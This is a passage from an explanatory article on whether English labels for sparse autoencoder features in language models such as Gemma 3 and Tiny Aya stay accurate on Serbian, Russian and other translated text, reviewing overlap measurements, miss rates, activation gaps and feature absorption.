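The difference between scripts might come from tokenization, because Gemma splits the Cyrillic version of a Serbian sentence into about five more tokens than the Latin version and so processes different pieces of text. Karne found that sentences with a larger difference in token count had slightly less overlap (a correlation of −0.17), which explains about 3% of the variation in overlap. The difference in token count had no detectable relation to the number of active features.

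The order of the comparisons also stayed the same with SAEs that allow more active features and with SAEs 16 times as wide, although overlap was lower throughout in the wider ones. Averaging over all tokens instead of using only the last one did not change the order either, but the results then varied erratically from layer to layer.

Karne repeated the comparisons on Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B and found the same general structure, with noisier curves in the smallest model. Llama-3.1-8B was a harder test because its SAEs, dictionary size and tokenizer all differ from Gemma's. Script still mattered least, and the overlap between English and Russian again peaked in the middle layers, well above the baseline. But the mean overlap between the two Serbian scripts was only 0.48, compared with 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B.

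The order of the effects is better established than their size. Changing the alphabet in Llama removes about as much of the active feature set as changing from Serbian to Russian does in Gemma. The experiment can't separate the model's contribution from the SAE's, and a figure such as 0.39 applies only to the model and SAE that produced it.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that script has a mild effect. The researchers converted FLORES+ sentences from languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters, then compared the features associated with each language in its native script and in Latin letters. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and the converted text shared almost no features with English either.

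Verma and colleagues looked only at features that fire mainly on particular languages, which are the ones most likely to depend on spelling, while Karne counted every feature active on a sentence. Hindi that a program has converted to Latin letters is also less natural than Serbian in Latin letters, which Serbian speakers write every day. Both results can be right if most of a sentence's active features stay active when the script changes but the few that identify its language don't.

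### A model built for 70 languages

Gemma and Llama are trained mostly on text in a few large languages. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes an experiment on Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages. The model comes in four variants: a balanced one called Global and three adapted to regions of Asia and Africa. The team trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 in each variant, using text balanced across languages. They then ran about 1,000 parallel sentences in each of 61 languages through the models.

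They sorted features by where they fired. A feature counted as language-specific if at least 60% of its firing was in one language, as script-specific if at least half was in one writing system, and as universal if it was spread widely across scripts. In the Global variant, the groups came out as follows:

| Type of feature | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 12,504 | about 76% |
| Mixed | 2,640 | about 16% |
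| Script-specific | 975 | about 6% |
| Language-specific | 226 | about 1.4% |

Other researchers have also found that few features belong to a single language. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues) reported that some features are strongly tied to specific languages, and Cohere Labs considers its own result consistent with that finding. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) counts 540 language-specific features among two million in Llama 3.2 1B, or 0.03%. That is about a fiftieth of Tiny Aya's share, but the two studies used different models, SAEs and criteria, so the gap doesn't show that Tiny Aya separates its languages more.

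The 76% refers to universal features, which fire in many languages but not necessarily on the same sentences in each, so it doesn't measure how many features survive translation. A feature that fired on sports in Thai and on weather in Welsh could be universal by this definition, yet a label based on its Thai examples would be wrong in Welsh. Karne's overlaps come from versions of the same sentence, so they are closer to what a user of labels needs to know.

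### Irish and the number of active features

In the Tiny Aya study, the number of active features varied more by language than the researchers expected. An average Irish token activated about 645 features, compared with 398 for Welsh, 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Even without Irish and Welsh, the averages differed by a factor of 2.4, from 90 for Gujarati to about 218 for Yoruba and Malagasy.

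This difference distorted the first attempt to count language-specific features. A hypothetical feature that accounts for one in every 1,000 firings in both Irish and Gujarati would fire about 645 times per 1,000 tokens in Irish and 90 times in Gujarati. A study of just these two languages that used raw counts would find 88% of the feature's firings in Irish and classify it as an Irish feature, although it has the same share of activity in both.

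In the real data, the raw rule assigned 752 of 941 language-specific features to Irish. Giving every language an equal total amount of firing before calculating the shares reduced the number to 226. Irish still had 93 of these, and Irish and Welsh together had just over half. Forty of the 61 languages had one or none. After the correction, the Global variant also no longer appeared to have more specialized features than the regional ones.

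Cohere Labs doesn't know why the counts differ so much. Tokenization seems a poor explanation, because languages that the tokenizer splits more finely tended, if anything, to have slightly fewer active features per token. But the ranking changes when the team counts features per character, and Gujarati moves from last to around the middle. The model may represent some languages more elaborately or more redundantly, or the SAE may need a larger number of weak features to reconstruct them.

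Whatever their cause, these differences in the number of active features can lower the overlap between languages even when no feature is missing. For example, if an English token activates 143 features and an Irish token activates those same 143 plus another 502, the Jaccard overlap is only 0.22, although every English feature has carried over.

Extra activity also makes each firing less informative. From the team's figures, an average feature fires on about 3.9% of Irish tokens but 0.5% of Gujarati tokens, so the control with unrelated sentences matters more in Irish.

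### The Tiny Aya team's warnings

The SAEs averaged about 140 active features per token, against a training target of 64. The team warns that some weakly active features may count as universal only because the SAEs were less sparse than intended. It is more confident that shared features predominate than it is in the exact figure of 76%, and it trusts ratios between languages more than absolute counts. It studied one layer with one SAE size and one training run, and didn't test other cutoffs for sorting the features.

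The test sentences could also make features look more widely shared than they would in ordinary writing, because parallel news text repeats the same names and technical terms in every language. Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu were missing from the SAEs' training text, which weakens any conclusion about the variant adapted to Africa and West Asia. The four variants had similar numbers of each type of feature, but the team trained their SAEs separately, so similar totals can't show that the variants kept the same features.

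The team also had a language model label the features from their strongest examples in the multilingual test set. Some labels correctly named a language, such as those for a feature that responds to the Javanese relative pronoun *sing* and another that responds to German pronouns and particles. But a feature labeled as Japanese politeness activated most strongly on a Tamil token. Even with examples drawn from many languages, the label didn't match the strongest example for a meaningful fraction of features, so the team relies only on labels that it checked by hand. The model labeled the features in one quick pass, and a more careful procedure might do better.

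Even when a feature's language label is accurate, its activity may not indicate how good an answer is. When the team asked Tiny Aya about Ayutthaya, Thailand's former royal capital, it described an Indian television actress in fluent Thai. Across 30 Thai answers, the activity of the Thai features had almost no correlation with quality (0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 0.41), though 30 answers are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The features did become less active when the model switched out of Thai, as their labels would lead a user to expect.

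### From a set to a single label

The same average overlap can result from very different behavior by individual features. Suppose an English sentence activates 22 features and 12 of them also fire on its Russian paraphrase. Every feature might carry over about 55% of the time, which would make every label unreliable in Russian. Or 12 features might always carry over and the other ten never do, in which case 12 labels would hold completely in Russian and ten would not hold at all.

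The features that carry over may also be the least interesting ones to label. About five of those 12 would fire on an unrelated Russian sentence too. If those five always carry over, only seven of the remaining 17 do (41%), though this is a rough estimate from averages. A feature labeled "airport" is probably among the 17, since it shouldn't fire on unrelated sentences, so it could be less likely to carry over than the overall rate implies.

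Overlap can also overstate the damage done by translation. If the "airport" feature stops activating in Russian and a broader "transport" feature activates instead, the overlap falls even though the model has kept much of the meaning. Karne raises this possibility and leaves it to future work.

The set comparisons are good evidence against these models having a separate dictionary of features for each language, in which case English labels would have little chance of holding in other languages. In Gemma-3-27B, a feature active on an English sentence has a slightly better than even chance of firing on the Russian paraphrase, and about a three in four chance of firing on an English paraphrase. Those odds are for a feature picked at random, whatever its label. Testing whether the label "airport" holds in Serbian requires tracking that particular feature across versions of a sentence, as Karne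 did in a separate test of labeled features.

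## How often labeled features stay silent on translated text

Karne tracked individual labeled features across English and Serbian versions of the same 300 sentences used to compare whole sets of active features. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether English labels hold in another language.

### Choosing features with content labels

Karne first listed the Gemma-3-27B features that fired at the end of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so Karne interprets a feature that fires on both as responding to their meaning.

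Neuronpedia had labels for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 of the model's 62 layers. Karne downloaded two sets in May 2026, one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the site's default labeler. A newer Claude model then sorted the labels by type. Karne kept those that describe a topic or meaning and dropped those about spelling, formatting, particular tokens or a language. A feature labeled "Cyrillic characters" should be silent on Latin text, so its silence there wouldn't count against the label.

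The last step was to check whether each remaining feature fired on four other versions of the same sentence: the English paraphrase, the Russian original, and the Serbian translation in Cyrillic and in Latin script. Each combination of a feature and a sentence is one case.

At layer 16, 437 features had fired on both the English and the Russian text, and the filter kept 287 of them. The 150 it removed accounted for 78% of the cases, because they had fired on about 25 sentences each, compared with fewer than four for the ones it kept. Features that fire at the end of so many different sentences are unlikely to be about any one topic.

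Other researchers have found similar features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) traced most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages in BLOOM, a multilingual model, to features that detect punctuation or parentheses. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features most consistently active across six languages just before a model answers a problem. Most of them responded to periods, colons and the start of a new step.

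So firing in two languages is weak evidence on its own that a feature responds to meaning. Karne's test depends heavily on the filter, which uses only the label. If a label names a topic but the feature partly responds to something else, the filter keeps the feature in the test.

### Miss rates by layer

With Sonnet's labels, the features missed the other versions at these rates:

| Layer | Cases | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
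|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,072 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 2,236 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 2,143 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 1,392 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 16, features failed to fire on the Serbian Cyrillic text about six percentage points more often than on English paraphrases, but the true gap could be small. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 12.5% to 18.4% for the paraphrases and from 15.8% to 28.8% for the Serbian text. At layer 53, the intervals are far apart, at 5.8% to 9.0% for the paraphrases and 30.7% to 38.6% for the Serbian text, though features still fired on the Serbian text about two-thirds of the time.

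According to Karne's abstract, the Serbian miss rate is up to four times the English one. That ratio compares the average for the two Serbian alphabets at layer 53, 30.1%, with the 7.3% for English paraphrases. The Serbian average is only about twice the 15.4% for Russian originals. Serbian Cyrillic alone has 4.7 times the English rate and 2.2 times the Russian one. With Gemini's labels, which left a somewhat different set of features in the test, the Serbian average at layer 53 was 26.3%, or 3.3 times the English rate and twice the Russian one.

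The ratio of the Serbian miss rate to the English one grew between layers 16 and 53 because the Serbian average rose by 9 points and the English rate fell by 7.5. If the English rate had stayed at 14.8%, the features would have missed Serbian twice as often as English at layer 53. Karne considers the improvement within English a new observation and has no explanation for it.

The English comparison shows how much translation adds to the ordinary effect of rewording. The Russian figure of 15.4% measures how often a feature that fired on one Russian version of a sentence stays silent on another, not how often features active in English stay silent on Russian. The 15.4% is twice the English rate for the same kind of change, so features seem to be more sensitive to wording in Russian than in English. If this is also true of Serbian, some of the Serbian misses may come from the wording rather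 than the language.

### Misses on unrelated sentences

The same features missed 77% to 96% of unrelated sentences, depending on the layer and language. A Serbian miss rate of 35% is therefore much closer to what happens on a paraphrase than to what happens on unrelated text. Converting the misses into firing rates makes the comparison easier:

| Layer and language | Fires on another version of the sentence | Fires on an unrelated sentence |
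|---|---|---|
| 16, English | 85.2% | 21.7% |
| 16, Serbian Cyrillic | 78.7% | 22.4% |
| 53, English | 92.7% | 5.5% |
| 53, Serbian Cyrillic | 65.4% | 3.7% |

At layer 53, a feature was about 17 times as likely to fire on an English paraphrase as on an unrelated English sentence, and the ratio for Serbian Cyrillic was about 18. So when one of these features does fire on a Serbian sentence, it indicates shared content about as reliably as it would in English.

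A feature's silence is a much less reliable sign in Serbian than in English that its topic is absent. In English, a feature was 13 times as likely to be silent on an unrelated sentence as on a paraphrase, but in Serbian Cyrillic it was less than three times as likely. Someone using a feature to collect Serbian examples of a topic would therefore miss many, but the ones they found would be about as reliable as in English.

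At layer 16, the languages differ little, but the features are less selective in all of them. They fired on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences on average, though this average is uncertain. For Serbian Cyrillic, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 34%. A few features that passed the filter but still fire on many sentences probably account for much of this firing.

### Three features and their missed sentences

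Some of the misses in Karne's examples are plain failures. Sonnet labeled feature 4430 at layer 40 "mice", and Gemini labeled it "animals in studies". The feature fired on a scientist's remark about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic when the remark was in English, Russian, or Serbian in Latin script, but not when the same Serbian words were in Cyrillic.

By contrast, feature 8424 at the same layer, which both labelers called "diseases and conditions", fired on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases and dangerous animals but not on the Latin version. Latin script performs better on average, but it does not do so in every case.

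Other examples are harder to judge. Sonnet labeled feature 12994 at layer 53 "policy and government", and the feature did not activate on a Cyrillic sentence about spending money on flood-proof houses, better water management and a wider range of crops. A government might do that, but the sentence doesn't mention one. As with the "historical events" feature and the photographer's death, the label may already have been wrong about the English sentence.

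### Karne's check of 60 misses

To find out how common such cases are, Karne checked 60 misses by hand. The sample had 15 misses from each layer, half were in each Serbian alphabet, and no feature appeared more than once. For each miss, Karne compared the label with the feature's strongest examples on Neuronpedia, then looked for the labeled concept in the missed sentence.

| Question | Yes | Yes or partly | 95% interval for "yes or partly" |
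|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label describe the feature's strongest examples? | 83% | 92% | 82% to 96% |
| Is the labeled concept in the missed sentence? | 42% | 58% | 46% to 70% |

The labels mostly described the text they came from accurately. But in 25 of the 60 misses, the sentence did not contain the labeled concept. The feature had still fired on the English and Russian versions, so something else must have activated it. Karne concludes that a label can fit a feature's strongest examples without describing how the feature behaves elsewhere.

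That conclusion is sound, but it covers two different problems. In some cases the concept is present and the feature stays silent, so the label fails in Serbian. In the others the concept is absent, which means the label had already failed in English and a monolingual test could have found the error. Only the first group supports the claim that English labels fail on translated text. It makes up somewhat more than half of the sample, or less than half under the strict standard.

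How much this lowers the Serbian miss rate depends on how often the concept was present when the feature fired, which Karne didn't check. The average miss rate at layer 53 is 30.1%. If 58% of those misses are genuine, there are 17.6 genuine misses in every 100 cases. If the concept was present in all of the 69.9 cases where the feature fired, the corrected miss rate is 17.6 out of 87.5, or 20%. If it was present in only 58% of them, the rate stays at 30%.

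The true figure is probably between these two. Labels tend to fit a feature's strong activations better than its weak ones, and strong activations are more likely to persist after translation, so the concept should be present more often in the hits than in the misses. This is a guess about cases nobody has examined, and the sample of misses is small. At layer 53, the concept was at least partly present in 8 of 15 misses.

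The ratio of four is even less certain. Karne only checked Serbian misses, and the English misses may include just as many sentences without the concept. In that case both rates would fall and the ratio might barely change. The miss rates are still good evidence that these features respond less consistently in Serbian than in English. They are weaker evidence about labels, because the main test uses labels only to decide which features to include and doesn't compare them with the sentences.

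In the deeper layers, the results are similar without the label filter. At layer 31, for example, features did not fire on 22.9% of the Cyrillic versions without the filter and 22.6% with it. At layer 16, the rate was 14.8% without the filter and 21.3% with it, because the unfiltered pool includes features that fire on many sentences. Features with topic labels were no more consistent across the two languages than features in general.

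### Selection, sentence endings and translation quality

Karne's selection rule can exaggerate the gap between Serbian and the other two languages, but it also leaves out every feature that fires in English and not in Russian. Many of those features would probably fail to fire in Serbian too, because Russian and Serbian are closely related. Karne therefore considers the Serbian miss rates conservative estimates for features in general. Someone who picks a feature by its English label usually doesn't know whether it fires in Russian, so they could expect more misses than the table shows.

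Reading only the last token probably has the opposite effect, because it ignores features that fired earlier in the sentence. Karne tried other ways of combining tokens for the overlap results but not for the miss rates, so it isn't clear how many misses reading every token would remove or how much false firing it would add.

Poor Serbian translation is unlikely to explain the gap. The main figures come from professional translations, and the machine-translated Serbian paraphrases had almost the same miss rates at layer 53 (24.8% in Latin script and 33.6% in Cyrillic). The miss rate was about three percentage points higher for Cyrillic paraphrases that native speakers had corrected than for those they had accepted unchanged, but the interval for that difference included zero when Karne allowed for differences between sentences.

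The Cyrillic miss rate varied modestly by topic. Across all four layers, it ranged from 23.8% for science and technology to 30.8% for culture and entertainment, so no single topic produced the result.

A user can't tell from the averages which labels to distrust. The previous comparisons don't show whether most features carry over some of the time or some features carry over all of the time. Karne's test tracks features individually, but at layer 53 it has only about 2.5 sentences per feature. If a feature misses one of two Serbian sentences, it could be unreliable, or the miss could be chance. To rate a single label, a tester would need dozens of sentences about its concept, such as the 100 airport sentences in the invented example.

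### Smaller models and other languages

Karne repeated the label test on two smaller Gemma 3 models with Gemini's labels. The table shows the deepest layer tested in each.

| Model | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, layer 22 | 5.9% | 14.1% | 49.4% | 58.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 41 | 10.0% | 13.6% | 27.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 53 | 7.9% | 12.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% |

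In the smallest model, the features missed more than half of the Serbian sentences, about nine times the English rate. The Serbian average is a rough estimate, with an interval from 43% to 67%, but the difference between the models is large. The Serbian rate falls as the model grows, while the English and Russian rates barely change. The Serbian rate may be lower still in models larger than 27 billion parameters, but three models from one family are too few to predict how much lower. Each model also has its own SAEs, which could contribute to the difference between models.

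Karne reran the overlap comparisons on Llama but not the label test, so the miss rates come only from Gemma 3. Evidence from a related method suggests that model family matters. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's token activity into clusters instead of training an SAE, then measured how often an English sentence and its Mandarin translation activated the same clusters. Across 5,000 translated pairs from Tatoeba, a public collection of example sentences, sharing was strongest in Alibaba's Qwen models, weaker in Llama and absent in GPT-2, which they included as an English-only model. Clusters aren't SAE features and Karne didn't test them, but the result is a reason not to apply a miss rate from Gemma to other models.

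Some features do carry over almost completely. *"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) looked for features that represent negation in Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Using only English text, the researchers chose the feature in each model that best added or removed a negation when they changed its value. They then tested these features in four languages, including English and Vietnamese. All three features largely separated negated sentences from affirmative ones in all four languages.

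This shows what is possible, but it may not be typical, because the researchers picked one feature from each model's many thousands and chose it for its effect on the output rather than its label. Negation is also unusually common, appearing in almost every text in any language. A feature for Olympic athletes or mice is trained on far fewer Serbian examples.

### Activation strength in nine languages

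Sin and colleagues covered more languages than Karne and measured how strongly features activate instead of how often they fire. They worked with Gemma-2-2B, Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for all 26 of its layers, and the English phrases that Neuronpedia lists as each feature's strongest examples. They machine-translated these phrases into nine languages, producing a dataset of about six million phrases.

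They compared a higher-resource group of languages, which included Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian, with a lower-resource group of Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam. They report that mean activation was 26.27% lower in the lower-resource group at layer 6 and 19.89% lower at layer 25, the last layer.

The loss relative to English appears to be much larger than these figures. The paper also gives each language's activation as a fraction of the English level, averaged over all layers. This fraction averages about 0.44 for the four higher-resource languages and 0.21 for the other five. The paper's formula divides the difference by the higher-resource level, which would make the gap 52%. But the plain difference is 0.23, almost exactly the mean of the 26 reported gaps (22.6%), so the published percentages are probably percentage points of the English level. On that reading,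 a typical feature loses more than half its strength even in a higher-resource language such as Chinese or Russian, and about four fifths in the lower-resource group.

Much of that loss comes from starting with phrases that activate each feature near its maximum, and the study has no English paraphrases for comparison. It also has no unrelated phrases and doesn't filter for labels about content, so a feature for an English suffix, which should be silent in Malayalam, counts in the average the same as a feature for airports. The difference between the two groups of languages is more informative than either group's distance from English, though poorer machine translation for the lower-resource group could widen that difference.

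Features also vary a lot around these averages. For six of the nine languages, the ratio to English has a standard deviation above 0.3 and a mean between 0.30 and 0.57. Some features must keep most of their strength while others lose nearly all of it, and a user relying on a particular label would need to know which kind of feature it describes.

Sin and colleagues found that languages with weaker activations also had lower scores on three standard benchmarks, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.95. Each correlation used at most ten languages, and languages differ in many ways that could lower both activations and scores. In a more direct test of the connection, the researchers fine-tuned the model to bring its activations on translated phrases closer to the English ones. Activations in Malayalam at layer 20 rose by 88%, while accuracy in Malayalam rose by 1.4 points on one benchmark and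 fell by 4.0 and 2.4 points on the other two. All the scores were between 25% and 30%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so these changes are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that weak activations were limiting the model's accuracy.

### Whether the gap grows or shrinks with depth

Karne found that the Serbian disadvantage grows in deeper layers. Sin and colleagues instead describe a gap that peaks in early layers and then narrows, and they suggest that deeper layers rely more on representations shared between languages. Both studies used Google models and SAEs, which makes the disagreement harder to explain.

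Part of the difference comes from which layers the two papers compare. Sin and colleagues' gap rises and falls from layer to layer: 18.1% in layer 0, 26.3% in layer 6, 20.5% in layer 14, 23.7% in layer 19 and 19.9% in the last layer. Their summary compares the highest value with the last layer's. Karne has no labels from the first quarter or last eighth of the network. The next table matches Karne's four layers with those at about the same relative depth in the smaller model.

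| Depth in the network | Serbian minus English miss rate (Karne) | Serbian minus Russian miss rate (Karne) | Activation gap (Sin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26% (layers 16 and 7) | 6.3 points | 4.5 points | 25.6% |
| About 51% (layers 31 and 13) | 12.3 points | 7.8 points | 20.5% |
| About 66% (layers 40 and 16) | 14.9 points | 8.4 points | 21.5% |
| About 87% (layers 53 and 22) | 22.8 points | 14.7 points | 23.2% |

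In both studies, the gap grows from the middle of the network to the deepest matched layer, though Sin and colleagues' grows only slightly. Between a quarter and halfway through the network, Sin and colleagues' activation gap falls by five points while Karne's gap rises. The results may also differ in the final layers, where Sin and colleagues' gap drops again, but Karne has no label data there.

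The difference in measures could account for this, because mean activation can rise even as features fire less often. Suppose features in an early layer fire on 90% of translations at 60% of their English strength, and features in a later layer fire on 65% at full strength. Relative mean activation rises from 0.54 to 0.65 between the two layers, so the activation gap narrows, but the miss rate also rises, from 10% to 35%. Neither paper reports the figures needed to check whether real features behave like this.

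The studies also used different texts. Sin and colleagues used short fragments centered on the word that activated the feature most. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and translation replaces those words, so we would expect a large gap in early layers. Karne read features at the end of whole sentences, where a feature has to respond to something the model has carried forward from earlier words. Karne's requirement that features fire on Russian as well removes those tied to a single English word, which would make the gap in the earliest layer look smaller than in an unselected set of features.

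The SAEs that Sin and colleagues used also vary in sparsity. They average 59 active features per token at layer 3 and 141 at layer 2, with most of the rest near 75. Some of the changes from layer to layer may therefore come from the SAEs and not from the model. This variation can't easily explain a trend over many layers, but it could explain a difference of a few points between two layers.

Three other explanations for the growth with depth look less likely. Karne's filter for content labels doesn't produce it, since the Serbian Latin miss rate rises even more without the filter, from 14.4% at layer 16 to 24.3% at layer 53. Model size doesn't explain it either, because the growth is steepest in Gemma-3-1B, which is smaller than Sin and colleagues' model. In Gemma-3-1B, the Serbian average rises from 13.8% at layer 7 to 53.8% at layer 22. Translation errors would be the same at every layer,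 so they can raise the miss rate overall but can't easily make it grow with depth.

Studies of other models mostly find the least sharing near the output, which fits Karne's trend better. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, shared structure between languages is strongest in the early to middle layers, and languages become easier to tell apart in later layers. But in the Llama Scope SAEs for the same model, languages remained hard to tell apart at every depth, so an SAE doesn't always reproduce the pattern in the model it was trained on. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compared the features associated with toxic text in different languages and found the most sharing in the middle layers, less at both ends, and large differences between language pairs.

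Most of these results would fit together if the gap between languages were smallest in the middle layers, narrowing from the early layers, as Sin and colleagues found, and widening again towards the output, as Karne found. This still wouldn't explain Karne's earliest layer, where the Serbian gap is smaller than in the middle, or the late drop in Sin and colleagues' figures. The widening in the second half of the network has more support than the earlier narrowing, since it appears in three Gemma 3 models and with two sets of labels. Settling the rest would require recording whether each feature fires and how strongly, for the same features on the same translated sentences, at every layer.

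## Why a feature stays silent in another language

A wrong label alone can't explain why a feature stays silent in Serbian, because every feature in Karne's test had already responded to something in the English and Russian versions of the sentence. The feature may have responded too weakly to fire, or another feature may have fired instead. Serbian's script, its tokens or the scarcity of Serbian training text could cause either.

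### A weaker response and a fixed threshold

In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature with activation *a* and threshold θ goes silent when it loses more than this fraction of its strength:

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{a}$$

In Karne's data for layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, the median active feature has an activation 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% fall silences it (1 − 1/1.67 = 0.40). At the same layer, 11.6% of active features are within 10% of their threshold, and a fall of about 9% silences all of them (1 − 1/1.1 = 0.09). If translation weakened every feature by the same percentage, a 9% fall would produce a miss rate of about 12%, and a 40% fall would produce a miss rate of 50%. The miss rate for Serbian Cyrillic at this layer was about 23%, which would correspond to a uniform fall of between 9% and 40%.

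This is only a rough guide. The margins come from 80,578 cases where any feature fired on any of Karne's 3,600 texts, but the miss rate comes from labeled features that had fired in both English and Russian. Those features may have larger margins, because a strong response is more likely to survive a change of language. Real losses also vary, so the same miss rate could come from a few features losing nearly everything while the rest lose nothing.

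Sin and colleagues found much lower average activations on translated phrases, but averages can't show how many features crossed a threshold. They also found that the model's overall activity changed less than its features did. In the intermediate layers, the cosine similarity between the activity on an English phrase and on its translation mostly stayed above 0.8 (1 means that two vectors point the same way), except in Malayalam and Marathi. A feature can still go silent when the similarity is this high, because it depends on one direction among thousands, and two vectors can be similar overall but differ in that direction.

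The SAE's threshold can turn a weak response into silence, but nobody has established how many of the Serbian misses happen this way. Karne reports how far above the threshold the active features were, but not how far below it the silent ones fell. The encoder calculates that value before applying the threshold, so a researcher could record it for every missed sentence. Values just under the threshold would mean that the feature still responds to the Serbian text, while values no higher than on unrelated sentences would mean that it doesn't.

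### Losing a place among the strongest features

A TopK SAE keeps a set number of the strongest features instead of applying a fixed threshold, so a feature can go silent because other features activate more strongly. For example, if an SAE keeps three features and an English sentence activates "travel" at 8, "town" at 7, "airport" at 6 and "reputation" at 5, then "airport" is third and fires. If all four activations halve in Serbian, "airport" is still third and still fires, although a fixed threshold of 4 would have silenced it. But if the four activations stay the same and a feature for Serbian text activates at 9, "airport" drops to fourth and goes silent, even though its activation is still 6.

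Real SAEs keep more features than this. The Llama 3.2 1B SAEs used in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* keep 32 per token, so one or two language features would displace only the weakest of the others. This competition can't explain Karne's misses, because the SAEs Karne used give each feature its own threshold. It could affect the same test on a TopK SAE, so a miss rate from one type of SAE may not apply to the other.

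### Strengthening the weak features

If features respond too weakly in some languages, strengthening them might improve the model's answers. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics problems in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. They collected problems that a model solved in English but not in Thai, Korean or Vietnamese. They recorded the strongest feature at each token of an answer and kept the features that appeared in the correct English answers but never in the failed ones. They dropped the most common half of these features, which often reflect general patterns of writing, and the rarest tenth.

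While Gemma-2-9B answered in the other language, the researchers added these features' directions to its activations at layer 20. They scaled each direction according to how much stronger the feature was in correct English answers than in correct answers in the other language. The table shows the percentage of 311 problems the model solved.

| Language | No change | Selected features added | Random features added |
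|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 48.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
| Korean | 49.2% | 52.4% | 46.8% |
| Vietnamese | 48.2% | 51.8% | 52.3% |

English accuracy was 56.9%, so the selected features closed between 11% and 42% of the gap with English. In Vietnamese, however, random features did slightly better than the selected ones. With the selected features, the model solved three more problems in Thai and ten more in Korean. The researchers chose these features using answers to problems from the same benchmark.

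A second test gives better evidence that the features matter in English. Suppressing the selected features lowered English accuracy to between 50.2% and 54.0%, compared with about 55% when random features were suppressed. The results suggest that some useful features are underused in other languages, but they don't show that those features were silent or that their labels had failed. Song and colleagues selected the features because they were absent from the strongest features in failed answers, so the selection guarantees a difference.

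### Features tied to one language

Another possibility is that the model represents the same content in Serbian, but different features fire. Features tied to a single language are an obvious place to look. Deng and colleagues found them by running 100 parallel sentences in each of ten languages through three models. Their measure of how far feature *s* belongs to language *L* is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

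where μ is the feature's mean activation on text in that language and γ is the average of its means in the other nine. In most languages, one feature scored far above the rest, while a randomly chosen feature scored close to zero.

The measure is a difference, not a ratio, so a feature with a high score can still be active in other languages. A feature with a mean of 60 in French and 40 in every other language scores 20, the same as one with a mean of 20 in French and zero elsewhere. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

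The researchers then tested whether these features respond only to words of their own language. They had GPT-4o write simple sentences ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly after Spanish text than alone, though less strongly than a Spanish noun did. The feature for the noun's language also activated less strongly after Spanish text. Both effects were larger in deeper layers and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

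So a feature's response to the same word can change with the surrounding language. If content features behave similarly, an "airport" feature might respond less to the word "airport" when the surrounding text is Serbian. But this is still a guess, because the test used only five sentences per language and measured only language features.

To find out what the model uses these features for, Deng and colleagues removed the two strongest ones for a language while the model processed text. They subtracted the part of the activity vector **x** that lies along each feature's direction **d**, scaled to length one:

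$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

Removing features specific to one language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and only slightly worse in the others. In some layers, removing two French features together worsened its predictions of French text more than the two separate removals combined.

This shows that the model depends on these directions when it processes the language, but not that they carry the content missing from other features. A feature that fires on nearly all Serbian text can't by itself distinguish a sentence about airports from one about mice. Any feature that takes over from the "airport" feature has to respond to something narrower, such as travel in general or airports in Serbian text. The ablation would have been more informative here if the researchers had also recorded whether removing the language features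 changed the content features.

### Splitting and absorption

SAEs are known to divide a concept between features in two ways, and either could produce misses in translation.

The first possible reason is feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023. A concept that has one feature in a small SAE can have several in a larger one. "Math", for example, may become "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a case in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". An SAE could similarly have separate features for a Serbian word in Latin and in Cyrillic.

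The second is absorption, in which a general feature goes silent because a more specific one fires in its place. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature at layer 3 of the same model that appears to detect words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own feature. To test whether the "short" feature also represented the first letter, they trained a simple classifier to find the direction that represents "starts with S". The "short" feature's direction contained only about a fifth as much of this direction as the main feature's did, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly on that word, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's activity.

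Switching off the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Switching it off no longer had a significant effect after the "starts with S" part was removed from its direction. The model still had the first-letter information, but that information reached the output through a feature with a different label.

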